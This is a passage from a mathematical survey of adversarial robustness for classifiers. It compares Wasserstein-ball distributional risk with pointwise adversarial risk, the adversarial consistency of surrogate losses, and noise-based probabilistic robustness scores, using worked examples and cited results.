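For the reverse inequality, suppose the adversary moves all of each labelled input's mass to a point within $\varepsilon$ where the loss is largest. This transport plan moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball, and its average loss is $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$. If no point attains the largest loss, the adversary can come within any $\delta>0$ of it, and letting $\delta$ tend to 0 gives the same inequality.

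The same argument shows that randomness doesn't help this adversary. A plan may split an input's mass among many destinations, giving the input a probability distribution over perturbed versions (a perturbation kernel). But the average loss over destinations within $\varepsilon$ can't exceed the loss at the worst of them.

### Where measurability matters

The proof is complete for a finite dataset but has two gaps when $P$ is continuous. The largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, as a function of $x$, may not have a well-defined average, and the adversary's choices at different inputs may not form a measurable map. Staib and Jegelka's version of the equality implicitly assumes a measurable map that attains the largest loss at every input, which does not always exist. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) restricts the loss to functions that are continuous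 or take finitely many values, so that some point within $\varepsilon$ always attains the maximum.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, work out how little one has to assume. Consider two classes, 0 and 1, and a classifier that predicts 1 on a region $A$ and 0 elsewhere. The adversary can turn an input of class 0 into an error exactly when the input lies in the expanded set

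$$A^{\oplus\varepsilon}=\{x:\ d(x,a)\le\varepsilon\ \text{for some}\ a\in A\}.$$

Their central lemma states that, for a distribution $\mu$ of inputs,

$$\sup_{W_\infty(\mu,\mu')\le\varepsilon}\mu'(A)=\mu(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}).$$

By the lemma, the most mass an adversary can place in $A$ is the mass already within reach of $A$. To show that the two risks are equal, we apply the lemma to $A$ for class 0 and to its complement for class 1, then average the results, weighted by the class probabilities.

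The right-hand side may be undefined. Probability distributions assign probabilities to Borel sets, the sets that countable operations can build from open sets, and the expansion of a Borel set need not be Borel. Pydi and Jog show that it is always an analytic set (a continuous image of a Borel set), and every probability distribution extends to analytic sets. Their second argument, for Euclidean space, covers an even larger family of regions. The points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from $A$ form a set with holes at every small scale, so this set has zero volume. The expansion therefore differs from an open set by a set of zero volume, which makes it measurable.

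| Space | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polish (complete and separable metric) | Borel region, zero-one loss | Equality; a deterministic map attains the worst case |
| Euclidean | Lebesgue-measurable region, zero-one loss | Equality; a worst distribution exists, but the proof supplies no map |
| Polish | Upper semi-analytic loss (this includes every Borel loss) | Equality |
| Polish | Upper semicontinuous loss | Equality; a deterministic map attains the worst case |
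| Euclidean | Lebesgue-measurable loss | Equality |

For a network with continuous activations, both a continuous surrogate loss and the zero-one loss easily meet these conditions. The conditions matter for theorems that cover all classifiers, including irregular ones.

Some authors avoid the problem by using all points whose distance to $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$, which is a closed set and therefore measurable. This set can include points that the adversary can move into $A$ only by going slightly farther than $\varepsilon$. For example, if $A$ is the open interval $(0,1)$, the point $-\varepsilon$ is at distance $\varepsilon$ from $A$, but every point of $A$ is farther than $\varepsilon$ from it. Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space the two versions agree when both classes have densities.

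### Finite orders overshoot

A Wasserstein ball of finite order $p$ contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius, so $R_p(\varepsilon)\ge R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$. Staib and Jegelka state this inequality, as do Khim and Loh. It holds whether the classes share one budget, as in the definition of $R_p$, or each class has its own, as in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*. The two conventions coincide at $p=\infty$.

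A short calculation shows how soon a growing finite-order ball passes the pointwise value. Under zero-one loss, the pointwise attack only needs to move the inputs that it turns into errors. They make up a fraction $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)-R$ of the data, and none of them moves more than $\varepsilon$. The attack therefore fits into a $W_p$ ball of radius

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\,\big(R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)-R\big)^{1/p}.$$

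If a pointwise attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises a classifier's error from 5% to 15%, the worst-case error over a $W_1$ ball of radius $0.1\varepsilon$ or a $W_2$ ball of radius $0.32\varepsilon$ is at least 15%. The two risks can become equal at a smaller radius. For example, if distances to the decision boundary are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and $\varepsilon=0.08$, multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the increase in error gives a $W_1$ radius of 0.0064, but the risks are equal at 0.0032. Beyond the radius where they are equal, the distributional risk keeps rising until it reaches its ceiling at the critical radius, unless the pointwise attack had already reached that ceiling.

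Linear classifiers show the same gap under a surrogate loss. Let $f(x)=\theta^\top x+b$ with label $y=\pm1$, and take the hinge loss $\max\{0,\,1-yf(x)\}$. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can lower $yf(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures perturbations. It adds nothing to the loss of an input whose $yf(x)$ stays above 1. If $s$ is the share of inputs with positive loss after the attack, then

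$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)\le R+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,s.$$

When inputs are unbounded, the order-1 adversary can add the full $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, however small $s$ is, by moving a small amount of mass very far. Khim and Loh conclude that distributional robustness is a relatively conservative way to seek pointwise robustness when a good robust classifier exists.

### Three paths to the pointwise value

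The simplest way to move from the ordinary risk to the pointwise adversarial risk is to keep $p=\infty$ and raise the radius from 0 to $\varepsilon$. Each intermediate value is the pointwise adversarial risk for a smaller perturbation. In the uniform-distance example, the error rises linearly from 0 to 8% as the radius grows from 0 to 0.08. If all inputs are equally far from an error, the risk instead jumps when the radius reaches that distance.

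Raising the order at a fixed radius approaches the pointwise value from above. This path starts at $R_1(\varepsilon)$ rather than at the ordinary risk, so it connects the distributional risk to the pointwise risk and leaves the average loss out. To see why it arrives, note that a plan within the budget can move at most a share $(\varepsilon/r)^p$ of the mass farther than $r$. For a loss between 0 and 1, it follows that

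$$R_p(\varepsilon)\le R_{\mathrm{adv}}(r)+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^p\qquad\text{for every } r>\varepsilon.$$

At $r=2\varepsilon$ the last term is 50% for order 1, 25% for order 2, 6.25% for order 4 and about 0.1% for order 10. For every $r$ above $\varepsilon$, this term tends to zero as $p$ grows, so $R_p(\varepsilon)$ tends to $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$ unless the pointwise risk jumps just above $\varepsilon$. In the uniform example at radius 0.08, the error is 40% at order 1 and falls towards 8% as $p$ grows.

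One can also use both kinds of limit together. Forbid every move longer than $\varepsilon$, and in addition limit the average $p$-th power of the moves to a budget $b$. Call the resulting worst-case risk $C(b)$. The formula for it is a derivation from the duality theorem, not a quoted result. Set the transport cost to $d(x,x')^p$ for moves up to $\varepsilon$ and to infinity beyond. The adversary then never considers a destination farther than $\varepsilon$, and the theorem becomes

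$$C(b)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda b+\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\big(\ell(x',y)-\lambda\,d(x,x')^p\big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad b>0.$$

The proof by mixing plans still works, because a mixture of two plans that satisfy the cap also satisfies it. Therefore $C$ is concave in $b$.

At $b=0$ no mass can move, so $C(0)$ is the ordinary risk. Once $b\ge\varepsilon^p$, every move the cap allows fits within the budget, so the formula holds with $\lambda=0$ and $C(b)=R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$. For budgets in between, the risk stays between these two values. Like $R_p$ at finite order, it can jump only at zero. If all inputs lie at the same distance $D\le\varepsilon$ from an error, the error rate under the cap is $b/D^p$ until it reaches 1, so it grows linearly in $b$, whereas the error rate at infinite order jumps.

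The greedy attack is still best under zero-one loss, and it stops at distance $\varepsilon$. For the uniform-distance classifier with $\varepsilon=0.08$ and $p=1$, moving every input within $r$ of the boundary uses an average budget of $r^2/2$.

| Average budget $b$ | Error, no move longer than 0.08 | Error, no cap on moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0002 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.0008 | 4% | 4% |
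| 0.0032 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.0128 | 8% | 16% |
| 0.08 | 8% | 40% |

The dual formula gives the same figures. At $b=0.0008$ the best multiplier is $1/0.04=25$. The budget term is then 0.02 and the average net gain is $\int_0^{0.04}(1-25u)\,du=0.02$, for a total of 4%. At $b=0.0032$ the multiplier jumps from 12.5 to zero, because every input within reach is already an error and a larger budget cannot raise the risk. Up to that budget the cap has no effect, since the adversary starts with the nearest inputs. With a surrogate loss, the cap can matter at any budget, because the loss may keep rising beyond $\varepsilon$.

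### The best achievable risk as a game

The equality at $p=\infty$ has been most useful for finding how low the adversarial risk of any classifier can go. Pydi and Jog treat this as a game. One player chooses the region $A$, and the adversary chooses two distributions, $p_0'$ and $p_1'$, each within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the true class distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$, respectively. The adversary's payoff is the error rate.

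If the classifier commits first to a region $A$, the adversary's best reply yields the pointwise adversarial risk of $A$, by the equality, so the classifier picks the region that minimizes this risk. If the adversary commits first, the classifier faces two known distributions and predicts the more likely class at each point, which achieves the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach on that pair. Committing first can never help a player, but by the minimax theorem both orders of play give the same value here.

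In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog also prove that a best region and a worst pair exist and together form a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing a choice. For other Polish spaces, they prove that the two values are equal when any two points have a midpoint. An equilibrium up to an arbitrarily small error then always exists, though a best region may not. The hard limit on each move matters for this result, since earlier work had shown that a version of the game that penalizes perturbations instead of limiting them has no Nash equilibrium.

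For two equally common classes the value has a simple form:

$$\inf_A R_{\mathrm{adv}}(A)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\min_{p_0',\,p_1'}\mathrm{TV}(p_0',p_1')\Big)=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big).$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the share of mass on which two distributions fail to overlap, and $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of mass that any transport plan from $p_0$ to $p_1$ moves farther than $2\varepsilon$. The factor 2 appears because the adversary can move two inputs of different classes to their midpoint if they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and any classifier then gets one of them wrong. Pairing off as much mass as possible in this way shows that the risk is at least the value on the right. Strassen's theorem, a classical result on transport, shows that some region comes arbitrarily close to this bound. When the classes aren't equally common, the adversary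 pairs the rarer class with whichever part of the more common class lies closest to it.

For example, let both classes be Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart. Without an attack, the lowest possible error is 30.9%. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, the worst pair has each Gaussian shifted 0.25 towards the other, which raises the lowest possible error to 40.1%. From $\varepsilon=0.5$ onwards, the two curves coincide and the lowest possible error is 50%.

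The formula also shows that the gap between finite-order and pointwise risk can persist even when the classifier is free to adapt. Let class 0 be uniform on $[0,1]$, let every input of class 1 sit at 0, and set $\varepsilon=0.25$. Half of class 0 lies within 0.5 of the other class, so $D_\varepsilon=0.5$ and the best pointwise risk is 25%. A $W_1$ adversary with the same radius can halve every coordinate in class 0 and spread class 1 evenly over $[0,0.5]$, moving the points in each class an average distance of 0.25. Both classes are then uniform on $[0,0.5]$, so every classifier has an error of 50%. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* uses the same pair of classes with a radius of 0.75 and reports a pointwise value of 3/8, but its own formula gives a best pointwise risk of 50% at that radius, which leaves no gap.

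### Surrogate losses under attack

Adversarial training minimizes a surrogate loss, so it matters whether a low adversarial surrogate risk implies a low adversarial error rate. Suppose a network outputs a number $f(x)$, predicts the positive label when $f(x)>0$, and incurs the loss $\phi(yf(x))$, where $y=\pm1$ is the true label. The loss $\phi$ is adversarially consistent if, for every sequence of functions whose adversarial surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the adversarial error rate also approaches its minimum.

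Without an adversary, a convex loss is consistent whenever it slopes downwards at zero, which covers cross-entropy and the hinge loss. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, then found the exact condition for continuous, non-negative, non-increasing losses that tend to zero:

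$$\inf_\alpha\ \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big)<\phi(0).$$

No convex loss satisfies this condition, because the average of a convex function's values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is at least its value at 0. The ramp $\min(1,\max(1-\alpha/\rho,0))$, also known as the $\rho$-margin loss, satisfies it, as does a sigmoid shifted away from zero.

Their counterexample for the other losses gives both classes the same uniform distribution on a ball and sets $\varepsilon$ to the ball's diameter, so the adversary can move any input to any other point of the ball. The best possible error is 50%, which a constant prediction achieves. Now let $f_n$ equal $1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The adversary can always find a point with the wrong sign, so the error is 100% for every $n$. But the adversarial surrogate loss is $\phi(-1/n)$, which tends to the optimum $\phi(0)$.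 With cross-entropy and $n=100$, this loss is 0.698, against an optimum of 0.693.

A loss that satisfies the condition is high for outputs near zero, so a nearly optimal function must be clearly positive or clearly negative almost everywhere. The proof depends on a minimax theorem for surrogate losses over $W_\infty$ balls. If a sequence of functions approaches the minimum adversarial surrogate risk, then its ordinary surrogate risk on a worst pair of distributions approaches the minimum for that pair, and the pair becomes, in the limit, the strongest attack against the sequence. Frank and Niles-Weed show that both properties carry over to the zero-one loss. For the ramp loss, they also show that the adversarial error exceeds its minimum by at most as much as the adversarial surrogate risk exceeds its own.

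The counterexample is an extreme case. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) examines which data distributions cause the failure. If the data have a density, a standard convex loss is adversarially consistent for them exactly when the region with the lowest adversarial error is unique, apart from changes that don't affect that error. For the two equal-width Gaussians, the region is unique when $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means. When $\varepsilon$ equals half the distance, the two distributions in the worst pair coincide, and quite different regions have equally low adversarial error. For two Gaussians with the same mean and different widths, the region is unique at every $\varepsilon$. Frank also gives a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive $\varepsilon$ even though the best ordinary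 classifier is unique. A general criterion for well-behaved data remains open.

Consistency is a statement about limits and gives no rate. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, supplies one. Suppose that, under a worst pair for the surrogate loss, the probability of the positive label at each input stays at least $\alpha$ away from one half. Let $C_\phi(\eta)$ be the smallest average loss when the positive label has probability $\eta$. If $C_\phi(\tfrac12-\alpha)<\phi(0)$, then

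$$\text{excess adversarial error}\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C_\phi(\tfrac12-\alpha)}\times\text{excess adversarial surrogate risk}.$$

In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie on two intervals at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the positive label has probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right, so $\alpha=1/4$. The factor is then 5.2 for the hinge loss and 20 for cross-entropy. An adversarial cross-entropy within 0.01 of its minimum therefore guarantees only that the adversarial error is within 20 percentage points of its own minimum, so a model with lower adversarial cross-entropy could still have higher adversarial error. The constant is probably too large, since the same theorem gives a factor of 5.2 for the ramp loss, for which Frank and Niles-Weed had proved a factor of 1.

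When some classifier has zero adversarial error, the factor improves to $1/\phi(0)$, which is 1 for the hinge loss and 1.44 for cross-entropy. A third bound covers convex losses whenever the best region is unique in the sense above, even if label probabilities come arbitrarily close to one half. For the equal-width Gaussians, this bound weakens as $\varepsilon$ approaches half the distance between the means and fails at that distance.

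All these results concern the best functions overall, unrestricted by a network architecture or a finite sample. They also depend on the cap on how far each point can move. Pydi and Jog leave open whether their characterizations of the best achievable risk extend to other perturbation models. Frank and Niles-Weed note that their consistency proof would carry over to any set of perturbations for which similar existence and minimax theorems hold.

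## What distributional and per-input probabilistic guarantees each promise

Sensor noise, dust on a lens and image compression alter inputs, but no adversary chooses these changes to cause an error. A guarantee for such settings can therefore assume random noise instead of an adversary. It is easier to meet than a guarantee over a Wasserstein ball, and it covers different events.

### Two scores for random noise

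A perturbation kernel $m_x$ gives each input $x$ its own distribution over perturbed versions $x'$, for example the uniform distribution over all points within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The noise-averaged risk is the average loss over both the data and the noise:

$$R_{\mathrm{noise}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim m_x}\,[\ell(x',y)].$$

Training on randomly perturbed copies of the data, a common form of data augmentation, minimizes this risk.

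The average can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose one classifier gets 2% of the noisy versions of every input wrong, while another gets every noisy version of 2% of the inputs wrong and makes no other mistakes. Both have a noise-averaged error of 2%. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, tell them apart by judging each input separately. An input fails if the classifier $h$ gets more than a fraction $\rho$ of its noisy versions wrong, and the score is the share of inputs that fail:

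$$T_\rho=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\Pr_{x'\sim m_x}\big[h(x')\neq y\big]>\rho\Big].$$

At $\rho=0.1$ the first classifier scores 0% and the second 2%. For a surrogate loss, the criterion assigns each input the smallest number that the input's loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. This number is called the value at risk in finance. Robey and colleagues train on the conditional value at risk instead because it is easier to minimize.

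Under zero-one loss, each score limits the other. Every input that fails adds more than $\rho$ to the noise-averaged error, and every input that passes adds at most $\rho$, so

$$\rho\,T_\rho\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{noise}}\;\le\;T_\rho+\rho\,(1-T_\rho).$$

### Random noise as one distribution in the ball

If the noise never moves an input farther than $\varepsilon$, applying it to inputs drawn from $P$ produces a distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$. The noise-averaged risk is the average loss under that distribution, so it can't exceed the pointwise adversarial risk, which is the largest average loss under any distribution in the ball.

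The tail criterion obeys the same limit under zero-one loss. An input that fails it has at least one wrong perturbation within $\varepsilon$, so a pointwise adversary could also turn that input into an error. Balls of finite order are larger still, which gives

$$\max\{R_{\mathrm{noise}},\,T_\rho\}\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;R_p(\varepsilon).$$

A bound on the distributional risk at radius $\varepsilon$ therefore limits both noise scores for every $\rho$ and every noise that stays within $\varepsilon$, even if we don't know which noise will occur.

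Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so when it is added to bounded data, no $W_\infty$ ball around the original distribution contains the result. A $W_2$ ball of radius $\sigma\sqrt d$ does contain it, because noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates has a root mean square length of $\sigma\sqrt d$. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so adding noise with $\sigma=0.01$ to each of them keeps the distribution within a $W_2$ distance of about 0.55.

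The earlier classifier, whose distances $u$ to an error are uniform on $[0,1]$, shows how far apart the scores can be. Put its inputs on a line with a single decision boundary, and let the noise be uniform on $[-0.08,0.08]$. An input closer than 0.08 crosses the boundary with probability $(0.08-u)/0.16$, so the noise-averaged error is

$$\int_0^{0.08}\frac{0.08-u}{0.16}\,du=2\%.$$

At $\rho=0.1$ an input fails when its crossing probability exceeds 0.1, which means $u<0.064$, so 6.4% of inputs fail.

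The gap between random and adversarial scores widens with the number of dimensions. Suppose the distances stay the same, but the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, the decision boundary is flat, and the noise is uniform over a Euclidean ball of radius 0.08. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. It is close to normal, with a standard deviation of $0.08/\sqrt{3074}\approx0.0014$, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly parallel to any given plane. An adversary can still move the input the full 0.08 perpendicular to the boundary.

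| Score at radius 0.08 | On a line | In 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-averaged error | 2% | 0.06% |
| Tail criterion, $\rho=0.1$ | 6.4% | 0.18% |
| Pointwise adversarial error | 8% | 8% |
| Worst error over the $W_2$ ball | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Worst error over the $W_1$ ball | 40% | 40% |

Robey and colleagues prove a version of this for the best linear classifier when the two classes are Gaussian with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the noise is uniform over a Euclidean ball. For any fixed $\rho \in (0, 1/2]$, the lowest achievable tail score exceeds the lowest ordinary error by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. At $\rho=0$ the gap doesn't shrink. For equally common classes with standard deviation 1 and means two units apart, in 3,072 dimensions with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the lowest ordinary error is 15.9%. It rises to 16.4% if 99% of perturbations must be harmless, and to 30.9%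 if all of them must be.

### What each guarantee covers

| Score | What is averaged | What an adversary chooses | Must the noise be known? | Can it be checked for one given input? | Can inputs share a budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-averaged risk | Inputs and noise | Nothing | Yes | No, it mixes all inputs | No |
| Tail criterion | Pass or fail, over inputs | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
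| Pointwise adversarial risk | Worst loss near each input | A perturbation for each input | No, only its maximum size | Yes | No |
| Distributional risk, finite $p$ | Loss under the worst distribution | The whole distribution | No, only its average size | No | Yes |

The last column accounts for most of the difference between the distributional risk and the other three. Moving a fraction $f$ of the inputs by a distance $D$ each costs $f^{1/p}D$, so a $W_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lets that fraction move by

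$$D=\frac{\varepsilon}{f^{1/p}}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.08$ the permitted distances are as follows.

| Fraction of inputs moved | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.113 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.253 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

If one camera in ten is faulty and the rest work perfectly, a $W_1$ guarantee with radius 0.08 covers faults that displace an image by up to 0.8, while a guarantee for noise of size 0.08 covers displacements only up to 0.08. But if no camera could produce a fault that large, the $W_1$ guarantee requires the classifier to withstand changes far larger than any that will occur.

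Either guarantee can hold where the other fails. First, consider a classifier on a line where all the data belong to one class. It predicts that class everywhere except on strips 0.0016 wide that recur every 0.16 units, and all the data lie between the strips. Noise uniform on $[-0.08,0.08]$ covers a window of length 0.16, which always contains strips of total width 0.0016. The classifier is therefore wrong on exactly 1% of the noisy versions of each input, and every input passes the tail criterion at $\rho=0.1$. But every input is within 0.0792 of a strip, so an adversary with radius 0.08 can push every input into one, and the distributional error is 100% at every Wasserstein order.

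For the opposite case, suppose that 95% of the inputs lie at distance 10 from the nearest error. Each of the other 5% sits at the centre of an island of correct predictions that extends 0.001 in either direction. A $W_1$ adversary with radius 0.08 can turn that 5% into errors using 0.00005 of its budget, and the rest is enough to move only 0.8% of the inputs a distance of 10. The worst-case error over the ball is therefore 5.8%, so the distributional guarantee is good. Yet for any input on an island, the classifier gets nearly 99% of the noisy versions wrong.

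A distributional bound thus limits how many inputs can be this fragile but doesn't identify them. On a finite dataset, it constrains each input only when the bound is smaller than the weight of a single input. With 10,000 equally weighted test images, the bound on worst-case error would have to be below 0.01%.

A distributional guarantee at one radius also does not cover larger noise. If every input lies at distance 0.5 from a boundary on a line, the worst-case error over the $W_1$ ball of radius 0.08 is 16%. But noise uniform on $[-1,1]$ pushes a quarter of each input's noisy versions across the boundary, so every input fails the per-input guarantee at $\rho=0.1$.

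### When the noise is unknown

Both noise scores depend on the choice of noise distribution $m_x$, which is often uniform or Gaussian for convenience. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single distribution with a set of permitted ones. For each input, it takes the lowest probability of a correct prediction over that set, then averages these probabilities over the data.

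If the set includes the fixed noise that an evaluator would otherwise have used, then

$$\text{adversarial robustness}\;\le\;\text{non-parametric robustness}\;\le\;\text{fixed-noise robustness}.$$

Each term is an accuracy, so lower means worse. The first inequality holds because any noise that causes errors must include at least one perturbation that causes an error, and an adversary could choose that perturbation every time. The second holds because a minimum over a set can't exceed the value at one of its members.

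When every noise distribution within the limit is permitted, the first two terms are equal, because a distribution can put all its probability on the worst perturbation. The unrestricted score is therefore one minus the pointwise adversarial risk. If the set instead contains only noise distributions that have a density, and the errors near each input have zero volume, the non-parametric robustness is 100%, even if an adversary can find an error next to every input.

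The guarantee therefore depends on the permitted set of noise distributions, and in particular on whether the noise may depend on the input or label. Suppose that in the example on a line the two classes are equally common and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. A miscalibrated sensor that shifts every input by 0.08 in the same direction moves only one class towards the boundary, so it causes an error of 4%, compared with 2% for uniform noise. No noise that is independent of both input and label can cause a larger error within the same limit. If the shift may depend on the label, it can move both classes towards the boundary and raise the error to the full pointwise value of 8%.

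To estimate the score for a trained classifier, Wang and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions. A small auxiliary network sets the mixture's weights, means and covariances from features of the image, its label, or both. They draw a perturbation at low resolution, enlarge it to the image's size, and squash it so that no pixel changes by more than the limit. They train the auxiliary network to reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label, then count the classifier's correct predictions on test images with newly drawn perturbations.

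Their main comparison covers four standard image classifiers on each of three datasets, with perturbations that change each pixel value by at most 16/255. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong adversarial attacks. Each figure is a share of only those images that the network classified correctly before any perturbation.

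| Dataset | Correct under uniform noise | Correct under fitted noise | Gap, in points | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4–97.2% | 74.5–86.8% | 8–21 | at most 0.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5–91.5% | 52.1–58.9% | 28–33 | at most 0.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.2–96.2% | 53.2–64.5% | 31–42 | 0% |

A fixed-noise score can depend heavily on the choice of noise. A network that withstands uniform noise on 95% of Tiny ImageNet pictures may withstand other random noise of the same maximum size on little more than half of them.

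Wang and colleagues note that the fitted accuracies are only upper bounds on the true minimum, because a mixture with a fixed number of components searches only part of the permitted set. Their measurements suggest that the difference is large. For one network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 64.9% under noise that depended only on the label, and to 36.9% when they fitted the same kind of noise directly to the pixels, without the low-resolution step. They left this variant out of the main comparison because its training was unstable and it would not scale to large images.

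They also conclude that noise with more dependence on the input gives lower estimates, but the figures for this network contradict that. Accuracy was 76.3% under noise that depended on both image and label, higher than the 64.9% under noise that depended on the label alone. Noise that can depend on both can also ignore the image, so its true minimum accuracy can't be higher than that of label-only noise, and the search must have stopped well above that minimum.

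Real disturbances can also fall outside the set. Blur, for example, can change a pixel value by more than the limit of 16/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the mildest level of motion blur left one network correct on 33.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 53.2% under fitted noise and 95.2% under uniform noise. A Wasserstein guarantee would have the same problem if its radius were too small, but a finite-order ball would allow a few images to change by more than the radius.

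### Misclassified inputs that pass the test

The tail criterion depends only on noisy versions of an input, so an input can pass even if the classifier gets the input itself wrong. In the example with thin strips, suppose the data are spread evenly along the line instead of avoiding the strips. The classifier then gets 1% of inputs wrong, because they lie on a strip. Only 1% of their noisy versions land on a strip, so these inputs pass, and the tail score is 0% even though the ordinary error is 1%.

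*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) identified this flaw. In its example, a decision region has a narrow spike that reaches one of two data points. The classifier mislabels that point, but the spike occupies so little of the surrounding ball that the point counts as robust. Classifiers with and without the spike both achieve the lowest possible score, so minimizing the score doesn't favor the one without it.

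Their repair makes an input fail if it is misclassified or if too many of its noisy versions are:

$$\widetilde T_\rho=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max\Big\{\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y],\;\mathbf 1\big[\Pr_{x'\sim m_x}[h(x')\neq y]>\rho\big]\Big\}\Big].$$

The repaired score equals the ordinary error plus the share of inputs that are classified correctly but fail the tail criterion. In the strip example, it is 1%. The second term counts only inputs near the decision boundary, and Bungert and colleagues show that related versions of it behave like a measure of the boundary's length. Minimizing the repaired score therefore balances fewer errors against a shorter, smoother boundary.

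The flaw also affects the claim that the tail criterion interpolates between average and worst-case performance. Robey and colleagues show that the best linear classifier in their Gaussian example moves from the adversarial optimum at $\rho=0$ to the ordinary optimum at $\rho=1/2$. Bungert and colleagues study interpolation for arbitrary binary classifiers, using a more gradual penalty. If the classifier mislabels a fraction $t$ of an input's noisy versions, the input's loss is $\min\{t/\rho,1\}$ instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at $t=\rho$. Under zero-one loss, this equals the conditional value at risk that Robey and colleagues use in training.

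At $\rho=1$ the unrepaired score with this penalty is the noise-averaged risk. The formula still makes sense for larger $\rho$, but as $\rho$ grows the penalty keeps shrinking and the unrepaired score tends to zero for every classifier, without ever becoming the ordinary risk. The repaired score tends to the ordinary risk because misclassified inputs always keep their full loss.

As $\rho$ falls to zero, the lowest achievable value of each score tends to the lowest achievable pointwise adversarial risk, provided that the noise reaches every part of the $\varepsilon$-ball, as uniform noise does. But classifiers that achieve these values can still be far from adversarially robust. In one of Bungert and colleagues' examples, three data points lie on a line. The first two are within $\varepsilon$ of each other and belong to class 0, with weights of 2/5 and 1/5. The third belongs to class 1 and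 has weight 2/5. One possible classifier assigns class 1 to the second point itself and to everything within $\varepsilon$ of the third, and class 0 everywhere else.

The classifier misclassifies the second point, which adds 1/5 to the loss. Noise around the first point lands exactly on the second with probability zero, so the first point adds nothing. The repaired score is therefore 1/5, the lowest possible. But an adversary can move the first point onto the second, which raises the pointwise adversarial risk to 3/5, compared with 1/5 for the best classifier.

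This happens because continuous noise has zero probability of hitting any given point, even one that carries data. Bungert and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the noise has a positive probability of landing wherever there are data within reach. Mixing uniform noise with draws from nearby data achieves this. With such noise, if the classifiers that minimize either score approach a limit as $\rho$ falls to zero, that limit minimizes the adversarial risk, up to changes on a set of probability zero.

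Bungert and colleagues also looked for the flaw in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They drew 100 noisy versions of each misclassified image. For the vast majority of these images, the network got all 100 versions wrong, but for some it got most of them right. In theory, training on the repaired score should eliminate images of the second kind, but it did not clearly reduce their number. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to sampling, since training can only approximate the tail of a distribution over thousands of pixel values. The repair also made little difference to accuracy, so although it corrects the definition, a practical benefit has not yet been shown.

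### Conservatism and cost

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, makes a practical case for evaluating models under random noise. Safety engineers set an acceptable failure rate and look for evidence that the system stays below it; they rarely require that failure be impossible. They can use the probability of an error under realistic noise in that assessment. Zhao associates the adversarial view with security, where an attacker looks for the worst perturbation.

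Robey and colleagues add that adversarial examples seem to occupy regions of very small volume, so requiring zero errors lowers accuracy to guard against events that would almost never occur by chance. They also construct sets of classifiers for which the amount of data needed to learn at $\rho=0$ can be made arbitrarily large, while the amount needed at a slightly higher $\rho$ stays constant.

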